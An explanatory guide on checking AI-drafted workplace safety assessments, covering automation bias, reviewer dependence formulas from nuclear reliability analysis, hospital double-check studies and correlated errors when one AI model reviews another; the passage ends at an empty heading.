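Hazards on both lists still need checking. Suppose the reviewer guessed that the pump weighed 40 kg and the draft also gives 40 kg, but the plate on the pump is marked 90 kg. The agreement would make the reviewer more confident in the wrong weight. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes this effect, known as false confirmation, in a study of pathologists who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake.

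The overlap between the lists can also give a rough idea of how many hazards are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

estimated total = (hazards on first list × hazards on second list) / hazards on both

For the students and ChatGPT, this gives (21 × 20) / 11, or about 38 types. They found 30 between them, so about eight would be missing from both lists. The method assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, so more than eight are probably missing. A single ten-line list is too short for a useful estimate, but a firm could pool the results of many similar jobs.

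When the lists disagree, a good explanation from the AI can point the reviewer to something worth checking, but the AI can also give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. In the skin study, correct advice raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it came with a language model's explanation, compared with 8.6 points when people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 points without it.

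In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, lead author Orson Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence. A reviewer who knows little about pumps should therefore settle the question by checking the plate or the manufacturer's manual.

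### Tracing rules, limits and numbers

A genuine rule may not apply to the workplace being checked. *Can ChatGPT help your workplace build health and safety policies?*, from WSPS, a safety association in Ontario, Canada, describes three questions that WSPS consultant Kristin Onorato put to ChatGPT. One was about the guards required on a pedestal grinder, a grinding machine on a stand. Onorato realised that the answer relied on US information. She warned that another user might have followed it and failed to meet Ontario's requirements.

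A reviewer could catch this mistake without memorizing Ontario's rules. The reviewer first checks which law the draft relies on. If the draft names a US regulation, the reviewer replaces it with the Ontario one and rechecks every guard and measurement. If it names no law, the reviewer looks up grinders in Ontario's regulations and compares the requirements with those in the draft. Measurements in inches or references to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, suggest an American source, but a draft can contain American rules without either clue.

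Onorato's other questions produced different errors. ChatGPT told her that British Columbia had no specific requirements on heat stress, although the province has one of Canada's strictest hot-weather programmes. When she asked what Ontario workplaces have to display, ChatGPT said that information about the safety committee "should" be posted, although the law requires it, and left out the employer's health and safety policy. So the reviewer needs to check a rule's country, date and exact wording, and read the surrounding sections for requirements that the draft omits.

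The free version of ChatGPT available to WSPS had no information about events after 2021 and did not list its sources. Current systems can search the web and link to regulations, so they should make these mistakes less often. WSPS also sells help with safety policies, which gives it an interest in showing that ChatGPT is a poor substitute. The examples are still good for testing a newer tool.

Links make checking easier, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that cites medical sources with 46 dermatology physicians. The physicians answered questions alone, looked at the system's answers and citations, then decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

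The physicians judged whether each citation supported the system's answer. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions with supportive citations may have been harder. Supportive citations were still a fairly good sign that the system was right. Among questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% when they did not.

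The reviewer has to open the source and check whether the passage applies to this equipment, this substance and these conditions. A genuine manufacturer's page about a smaller pump will not give the right lifting weight. For a site measurement, such as water temperature, the source is the person who took the reading with an instrument, and the record should include who that was and when they took it.

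### Looking for missing hazards

Comparing the lists reveals only hazards that the reviewer or the AI has already thought of. To find others, the reviewer closes the draft and goes through the job again in several ways.

| Search by | Question | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task step | What could hurt someone at each step, including setting up and clearing away? | The old pump drops when a fitter removes the last bolt |
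| Energy source | What is electrical, hot, pressurised, heavy, moving or chemically reactive? | Hot water remains trapped between two closed valves |
| Time | What will be different in an hour, after a break or at the end of the shift? | The night shift turns the power back on before the guard is in place |
| Nearby work | Who is working above, below or beside the crew, or shares its power and ventilation? | Solvent vapour from painting next door drifts into the plant room |

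Searching by energy source is useful because people notice some hazards more readily than others. *Automating Analysis of Construction Workers Viewing Patterns for Personalized Safety Training* (2018) cites research in which workers often paid attention to one type of hazard and ignored others. Someone who tends to look for things that could fall may need a prompt to think about pressure. The categories overlap, so the reviewer may find a hazard such as trapped water twice, but this does no harm.

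AI can also help people notice hazards while they work. In *AI-Driven Assistant for Worker Safety in Future Construction*, 105 students with a construction background laid bricks in a mixed-reality simulation while drones flew nearby. An assistant that alerted them by sound and on screen helped them notice approaching drones significantly faster. This is encouraging for hazards the assistant can detect, but a reviewer checking a draft must find the hazards it leaves out.

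### Looking for stronger controls

A draft can list every hazard and still protect people poorly. AI systems that wrote hazard studies for chemical plants relied heavily on procedures, so the reviewer should ask, for each serious hazard, why each stronger kind of control would be impracticable.

If the draft relies on training and careful lifting for the 90 kg pump, the reviewer should ask whether the fitters could use a hoist. If there is nowhere to attach one, they might use a wheeled lifting frame. A stronger control can bring its own hazards. A hoist, for example, needs a beam that can take the load. The reviewer therefore adds the new control to the task steps and checks those steps again.

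If a stronger control was rejected as "too expensive" or because there was "no time", the record should also include what the control would involve and who decided against it, because another reviewer may know that the firm already has a lifting frame in the next building.

### Accepting, amending or rejecting

The reviewer can accept a draft if it covers the serious hazards with adequate controls and the reviewer could trace every important rule and number in it. The reviewer should amend the draft if they can correct its problems and check the corrections. For example, after correcting the pump's weight from 40 kg to 90 kg, the reviewer must also recheck the number of people, the lifting equipment and the route out of the room.

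Rejecting the draft is better when the mistakes affect all of it, for example when it describes the wrong kind of pump or relies throughout on another country's law. Rejection is also right if a serious hazard depends on a fact that nobody can confirm before work starts. Time already spent correcting the draft is a poor reason to keep it, and starting again from the reviewer's hazard list may be faster and safer.

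The record can be brief if it is specific. The next reader learns far more from "Amended after site visit at 07:40: plate gives pump weight as 90 kg, draft said 40 kg, added lifting frame" than from "checked and approved". The reviewer should attach the original hazard list and note any hazard in the draft that they had missed. If they accept the draft, they should also record why, such as which rules they traced and what the crew confirmed.

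### Reminders and confidence signals

Firms may hope to improve this check by displaying warnings beside the draft. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of warning together in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors.

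One group of physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation. In the design registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colour showed three AI models' average confidence in the recommendation. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

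The trial's abstract gives one score for all six cases, so the effect on correct advice remains unclear. The average gain of 7.6 points could have come from a rise of 15.2 points on the flawed cases and no change on the correct ones. It could also have come from a rise of 20 points on the flawed cases and a fall of 4.8 on the correct ones, if the warnings made physicians doubt good advice.

In a workplace where only 5% of recommendations were flawed, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 0.8 points (0.05 × 15.2), while the second would lower it by about 3.6 points (0.95 × 4.8 − 0.05 × 20). A firm that tries such warnings should therefore measure separately how often reviewers correct bad advice and how often they spoil good advice.

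The trial also doesn't show which of the two aids helped. A general reminder is easy to copy, but the coloured signals are less certain to work for safety drafts. In the trial, the three models could assess each recommendation against the written case. On a worksite, they might give a draft full confidence because nobody had included the trapped water in the description.

### Why people miss rare errors

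People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A reviewer finds each statement in a draft more or less suspicious, and stops to check those above some cut-off. When errors are rare, most of the statements that seem a little odd turn out to be correct. A reviewer who keeps stopping to check correct statements learns to raise the cut-off, and then misses more of the errors.

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of finding signals among noise, gives the cut-off that minimises the total cost of missed errors and unnecessary checks:

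cut-off = d/2 + ln((1 − e) / (k × e)) / d

Here e is the share of statements that are wrong, and k is how many times worse it is to miss an error than to check a correct statement. The gap d is how much more suspicious wrong statements seem than correct ones on average, in standard deviations. The cut-off is measured from the average suspicion of a correct statement. The formula applies when suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for correct and wrong statements. The table uses an invented reviewer with d = 3.

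| AI's error rate | Errors missed if k = 1 | Errors left per 1,000 statements if k = 1 | Errors missed if k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 30 | 1% |
| 5% | 30% | 15 | 3% |
| 1% | 51% | 5 | 10% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, this reviewer goes from missing about one error in seven to missing half of them, without becoming less skilled. The reviewed drafts still improve, from 30 errors per 1,000 statements to 5. But that is only a sixfold drop, compared with a 20-fold drop in the AI's own errors, because the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

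The last column shows the benefit of treating a missed error as much worse than an unnecessary check. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who does this misses 10% of errors instead of 51%, but checks about 42 correct statements per 1,000 instead of one. The extra checks take time but need not damage the draft, as long as the reviewer changes a statement only after finding evidence that it is wrong.

Real reviewers won't follow the formula exactly, and direct evidence from safety documents is lacking. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports face-matching experiments, some with few mismatched faces, in which performance fell steeply whenever the AI was wrong. But rare mismatches are not the same as rare AI errors, and participants may have had little reason to look harder because their mistakes had no consequences for them.

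The medical experiments may overstate how well people would catch errors in safety drafts that are usually accurate. Physicians given flawed advice received deliberate errors in half their cases, and 12 of the 40 later mammograms had wrong suggestions. Someone who reviews accurate drafts every day might go weeks without finding a serious mistake. Fewer corrections could then mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewer has stopped looking for errors. A firm can find out which by placing known errors in some drafts.

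The formula doesn't cover omissions, because when a draft leaves out a hazard, there is no statement for the reviewer to suspect. A reviewer who writes the hazard list first has a reason to look for the trapped water, even if the last hundred drafts were faultless.

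## What second and third reviewers add

A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 20% of the errors in AI drafts and they work independently, the second misses 20% of the errors that got past the first, so 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% get past both. If the second reviewer trusts the first completely and signs without reading, 20% get past both, the same as with one reviewer.

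### The nuclear handbook's formulas

Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between those extremes. Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, written mainly for nuclear power plants, provides a way to estimate where. It has five levels of dependence, which is how much one person's miss raises the chance that the next person will miss the same thing. In the formulas, N is the share of errors that the second reviewer would miss when working independently.

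| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate when the first has missed the error | Result if N = 20% | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula, which can be written as:

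second reviewer's miss rate = d + (1 − d)N

Here d is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. At the high level (d = 1/2), the second reviewer in effect copies the first reviewer half the time and checks properly the other half, which gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.20) = 60%.

Based on the formula, a more skilled second reviewer may not help much. If dependence is high, switching to a second reviewer who would miss only 5% of errors alone lowers the joint miss rate from 12% to 10.5%. Keeping the original second reviewer and reducing dependence from high to low lowers it from 12% to 4.8%.

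The exact values are less trustworthy than the general pattern. Yang and Park point out that the values of d had no documented technical basis and the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park have started to estimate d from experiments in which students operated a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they list, d ranged from about 20% to 100%. But each estimate relies on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and because the list includes only pairs that failed together, it will tend to show high dependence. The students were also carrying out successive steps of a procedure, not checking a colleague's work.

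Analysts often choose a level of dependence by judgement. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, work through an example with two operators in a control room after a coolant leak. One works at the panels while the other spends most of the time on the telephone, directing a colleague elsewhere in the plant. Bell and Swain assume high dependence because the operator on the telephone would mostly rely on the other and catch only about half of the errors. A manager who countersigns risk assessments between calls is in much the same position.

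### Why reviewers miss the same errors

In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, written for the US nuclear regulator, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) attribute dependence to a mindset, such as a wrong idea of the situation that persists until new information corrects it. They consider dependence likely when the checker and operator know and trust each other and the checker doesn't use a form.

Safety reviewers can come to share a mindset in several ways. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's signature may assume that the draft is sound. If both reviewers rely on a work order that wrongly describes the pipes as empty, both will probably believe it. People who took the same training course tend to know the same hazards and have the same gaps. Time pressure makes it tempting to agree, because disagreeing can take much longer.

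*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of hospital rules that require two nurses to check a medicine. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse made proper checks less likely. The review also cites earlier work suggesting that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation.

Hiding the first review from the second reviewer removes only some of the dependence, because certain errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 35%. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall. Even if they never communicate, both miss 0.05² = 0.25% of the easy errors and 0.35² = 12.25% of the hard ones. Both therefore miss 6.25% of all errors, about the same as the handbook's figure for moderate dependence.

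Reviewers with different expertise can jointly miss fewer errors than the 4% expected if they missed errors independently. If each finds the other's hard errors easy, both miss only 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75%. The handbook's model can't represent this because, as Bell and Swain note, it covers only positive dependence. A pipefitter and an electrician won't complement each other this well, but they will probably overlook fewer of the same hazards than two pipefitters would.

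### Two uses for a third reviewer

Any one reviewer should be able to add a missing hazard to the list. If three independent reviewers each miss 20% of hazards, all three would miss only 0.20³ = 0.8%. Letting any reviewer object also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of correct items, the chance that at least one of the three objects to a given correct item is 1 − 0.90³, or about 27%. That is usually acceptable for a hazard list, since asking the crew about an unnecessary entry may take only a minute.

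The 0.8% is optimistic because reviewers will rarely be fully independent. Guidance from Whaley and colleagues has a rule to assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third, unless there is a compelling reason to assume less. At those levels, the share that all three reviewers miss would be about 3.8% (0.20 × 0.31 × 0.60). The rule is for checkers who look over an operator's shoulder, so reviewers who work separately may do better.

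Other questions need a single answer, such as whether a wheeled frame is safe for moving a 90 kg pump or the fitters need a hoist. Here, two reviewers can decide separately, and a third can settle the matter if they disagree. An error then gets through if both reviewers miss it, or if one misses it and the third reviewer sides with that person:

errors missed = N² + 2N(1 − N) × N

With N = 20%, this is 4% + (32% × 20%) = 10.4%, where 32% is the share of cases containing an error in which the first two reviewers disagree and need the third.

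| Arrangement | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, either of whom can object | 4% | 19% |
| Three reviewers, any of whom can object | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Using the third reviewer to settle disagreements produces about a tenth as many false alarms as letting any of the three object, but it misses 13 times as many errors. A firm that votes on whether the advice omits a hazard therefore loses most of the benefit of having three people look for omissions.

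The third reviewer will also spend most of their time on false alarms. Two reviewers who each wrongly flag 10% of correct items will disagree on about 18% of those items. If 5% of all items contain an error, about 91% of the disagreements will concern correct advice. A third reviewer who sees this every week may start to dismiss objections automatically. If the third reviewer sides more than half the time with the person who missed the error, the three reviewers will miss more errors than one reviewer working alone.

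### Double-checks in hospitals

Hospitals have studied second checkers more than most workplaces, and the results are fairly discouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking affected harm to patients.

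Even when double-checking reduces errors, the benefit can be small. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study with 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines after double-checks and 2.98 after single checks. If the second check caused the whole difference, nurses would need to do about 1,160 second checks to prevent one error.

One likely reason for the weak results is that few double-checks are independent. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes a study in which her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The hospital required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but nurses checked independently in only 1% of cases. In 93% of checks, the nurses shared information as they worked. Double-checking was not associated with fewer or less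 serious errors.

That study can't show how well independent checks work, because the nurses did so few. Its results were more encouraging for doses that didn't require a second check, with 29 errors per 100 doses when nurses chose to get one and 37 when they didn't. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which is when a second person is most useful.

Westbrook's team then tested independent checks in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses and planted errors. Nurses found 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double-checks. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, detection rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Less experienced nurses found 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double-checks, a difference that could be due to chance.

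These results allow a rough test of the nuclear formulas. Two nurses who each miss 33.7% of errors would both miss 11.4% if they were independent and 22.5% if dependence were high. In the simulation, the pairs missed 22.3%, close to the high-dependence figure. The match is partly luck and comes from a single trial, but it suggests that even checks designed to be independent may miss well over the 4% of errors in the opening example.

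Dependence may not be the whole explanation. Westbrook blames social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task, and reports that individual nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. The pairs still found more errors overall because the second nurse caught some the first had missed.

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks, which each take about six to nine minutes of a second nurse's time. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied one children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them, in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*. According to Westbrook, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase among 4,417 children over 40 months. That is reassuring, but other changes in the unit during that time could have hidden a small effect.

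ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* defends double checking. ECRI supports selective use, and Westbrook wants nurses to decide when a second check is worthwhile, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. ECRI lists a simulation by Douglass and colleagues in which nurses worked with or without a second checker. All of the pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of nurses working alone. But only 33% of the pairs noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9% of nurses working alone.

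Pfeiffer (2020) makes a distinction that may explain the difference. Comparing a medicine with its prescription takes attention, while noticing that the prescription itself is wrong takes critical thinking. Looking for a missing hazard is more like the second task. So a second reviewer may be very good at catching a wrong pump weight but much worse at noticing that hot water could be trapped between two valves.

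Second opinions can also help when reviewers are not strictly independent. ACEP Now's *Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* covers the CHARMED trial, which randomly assigned periods of work in French emergency departments to usual care or to regular discussions of patients between physicians. Adverse events affected 6.4% of patients with the discussions and 10.7% without them. Emergency physicians often treat patients alone with incomplete information, so a colleague's questions may reveal something new. A supervisor planning a job alone could benefit in the same way.

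### Settling disagreements in breast screening

Breast screening provides better evidence on the use of a third opinion, although it comes from other studies than the MASAI trial.

In 2018, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published an analysis of a year of records from 33 English breast screening centres, covering 805,206 women. Two readers examined each mammogram, and when they disagreed, one or more readers made a further decision, called arbitration. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women for more tests. Recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration lowered it to 4.08%. Of the 7,055 cancers that screening detected, the second reader alone had flagged 627 (8.9%).

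Consistent with the arithmetic above, a second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms, and arbitration removes many of those false alarms. The number of cancers both readers missed can't be known from the records. The extra cancers the second reader found tended to be smaller and of lower grade, so finding them may have mattered less than the count suggests.

In the more recent ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm (Dembrower et al., 2023), two radiologists and an AI system each assessed mammograms from 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. One radiologist and the AI together led to 261 detected cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. Adding the second radiologist to the first radiologist and the AI raised the total by eight, to 269.

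The same group later analyzed the discussions and found that the radiologists recalled about 5% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with about 14% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. But 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with about 3% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag.

Multiplying the two rates gives roughly 10 cancers per 1,000 AI flags and 5 per 1,000 flags from a single radiologist. The radiologists may have been too quick to dismiss the AI, although some of the difference could be because they chose only the most convincing AI flags. Either way, whoever settles a dispute about a safety draft should see the evidence for each side before learning who raised the objection, because a junior worker's concern could otherwise be dismissed too quickly as well.

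### When several people sign

Several signatures can make each person feel less responsible, because the first reviewer may expect the second to catch any mistakes and the second may assume the first has read carefully. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where the second check was "performative at best". One nurse said a familiar dose didn't need the whole process again because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is risky on a building site, where Wednesday's trench assessment may be wrong by Thursday morning.

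Giving each reviewer a separate question makes it harder for them to rely on one another. Specific questions also seem to help people find errors. In another simulation that ECRI lists, second nurses used a checklist to look for medicines meant for the wrong patient. They detected 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity.

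For the pump replacement, three people could divide the work like this.

| Reviewer | Question | Evidence to use |
|---|---|---|
| Safety adviser | Do the draft's rules, limits and weights apply to this job? | The regulations, the manual and the plate on the pump |
| Electrician | What could start the pump or make it live, and how will the fitters prove that it can't? | The isolation points and the night shift's plans |
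| One of the fitters | How will we actually do each step, and where might we have to improvise? | The plant room, the available tools and the last similar job |

When the three reviewers divide up all the questions, only one person looks for each error. If the electrician misses a second power supply, nobody else will be checking for one. So all three should also separately answer the question "What could kill or permanently injure someone on this job?" Any hazard that one of them names goes on the list.

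Each reviewer should save these answers before seeing anyone else's. They should then compare their answers, since the electrician may know why the fitter's concern matters. If they disagree about a control, the person who settles it should understand the subject and have no earlier decision to defend. It may also help not to tell the first reviewer whether a second review will follow, although this won't work for jobs that always need two reviews.

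The person who does the task should be one of the reviewers because they know things the paperwork leaves out, such as which valve sticks. But they may have become used to a hazard after years of working beside it, so their view shouldn't replace those of the other reviewers. If managers are in the room, the worker should speak first, before a senior person's opinion makes disagreement awkward.

Each reviewer should write what they checked beside their signature. A note such as "Tested both isolation points at 08:15" makes one person responsible for a particular fact, while three signatures under "reviewed and approved" leave it unclear whether anyone went to look. If the second reviewer only has time to read the first reviewer's notes and sign, the firm should count the draft as reviewed once.

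## Using another AI as a reviewer

A firm that is short of reviewers could have one AI system check what another wrote. This is cheap and takes minutes, but the second system may have the same gaps as the first. How much the review adds depends largely on what new information the second system brings.

| Arrangement | New information | What it might find in a draft for a trench with a diesel heater |
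|---|---|---|
| The same model rereads its draft | None | The draft gives two different trench depths |
| The same model starts again | Another sample of what the model can produce | The second draft includes carbon monoxide and the first doesn't |
| A different model reviews the draft | Whatever that model learned from different training | The heater's exhaust could collect in the trench |
| A model gets extra sources or a fixed checklist | The contents of the sources or checklist | The checklist asks for a gas test and the draft has none |

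In all four arrangements, the AI still can't see the trench.

### The same model again

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude found 28.3% of the errors when it reviewed the work in the original conversation, and 27.1% in a new conversation that contained only the finished text. A second review in the original conversation found 22.7% of the errors, and 21.0% of its comments matched a planted error, compared with 31.5% in the new conversation.

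A model can also reject its own good work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems, reviewed its solutions and revised those it rejected. It rejected 85% of its wrong answers but also 35% of its right ones. Accuracy rose from 52% to 58%, which could be due to chance. The false rejections did little damage only because the model usually gave the same answer again. Of the 18 right answers it rejected, it changed three to wrong ones.

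Finding an error is also easier than fixing it. On one task in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but their revisions did not reliably correct the errors. So it makes sense for an AI reviewer to flag problems and a person to decide what to change.

Running the model again can produce a different draft, and a hazard that appears in only one of them is worth checking. Agreement between runs is less informative, because any model that has learned the wrong exposure limit may repeat it every time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from students who put each question to a model 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard,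 so this error rate is a poor guide to routine safety advice.

### A different model

Tanveer also had gpt-oss-20b, from a different family of models, review the same 100 answers. It rejected only 56% of the wrong answers, but it also rejected just one of the 52 right ones, and accuracy rose to 64%. A much weaker model accepted almost everything and changed none of the final answers. A reviewer therefore needs to be capable as well as different from the model it reviews.

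*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on the same 150 planted errors. One review by Claude found 56 errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%).

Some of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 texts where every review worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Song's software matched comments to errors automatically, so it may have miscounted some. Both models missed the same 65 of the 150 errors.

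### How to calculate overlap

The simplest measure divides the errors that both reviewers found by those that either found, which is 35/85, or 41%, for Claude and GPT-5.4. But for safety the shared misses matter more. Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 0.627 × 0.573 = 35.9%, or about 54 errors, instead of 65. The correlation r puts this excess on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that both miss exactly the same errors:

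r = (share both miss − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and r is 0.31. When the miss rates are equal, r equals d, the degree of dependence between human reviewers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some overlap is normal for any two test-takers, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

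The overlap was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting can discard a correct answer that only one model gave, so a hazard that only one model lists should still go to a person.

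Choosing a reviewer from another model family may help less than expected. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the internal signals of 15 open models to estimate whether each model treated a claim as true. The correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another way of reading the signals, the share was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

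Rearranging the formula for r shows why the effect is small:

share both miss = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, lowering the correlation between their misses (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the errors they both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but replacing one reviewer with a model that misses 10% reduces shared misses to 6.3%.

### The effective number of reviewers

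When n reviewers make equally correlated errors, they are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent errors has 1/m of the variance of a single error, while the average of n errors with pairwise correlation r has (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of that variance. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the formula for the effective number of independent models, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Three models with r = 0.6 count as 3/2.2, or about 1.4.

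| Correlation | Two models | Three models | Nine models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

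The formula assumes that the reviewers are about equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation and that the firm averages their opinions. It also gives a rough estimate if the reviewers vote. The value of r should be measured on work similar to what the reviewers will check, since models that rarely make the same grammar errors may still make many of the same errors about trenches.

Even when these assumptions hold, the effective number does not show how often every reviewer misses the same error. Suppose three models each miss 20 of 100 errors, and each pair has 10 misses in common. Then r is 0.375 and the effective number is 1.7. Both figures are the same whether every pair shares the same 10 misses, so that 10 errors get past all three models, or each pair shares a different 10, so that none do.

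*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations between models' errors can't determine how often all the models fail together. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations, although a wrong answer key would also look like a shared failure. A firm that wants to know how many hazards all its reviewers miss has to count them.

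### Extra sources and checklists

*AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, then asked what was missing. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models scored 86% to 99.5% at spotting added text but averaged 56.9% lower at spotting removed text. This may be because a gap gives the model nothing to attend to. Inserting markers where text had been removed helped. Newer models may do much better, but a hazard nobody wrote down is harder to find than a deletion from a document the model can see.

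A checklist works somewhat like those markers, because a model can detect an empty line beside "gas test". The 2026 study found a similar benefit for AI-written clinical notes. An AI judge assessing a whole note could pass it with a fact missing, while checking each fact separately against the source could identify the gap.

Checklists and calculations can also catch mistakes that several models share. The five models in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* were nearly perfect when one reading exceeded its limit, but rarely or never gave a warning when several readings were high but each was just within its limit. A spreadsheet that adds up the combined exposure would avoid this mistake, which a sixth model might well repeat.

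### An AI tool that analyses its own hazards

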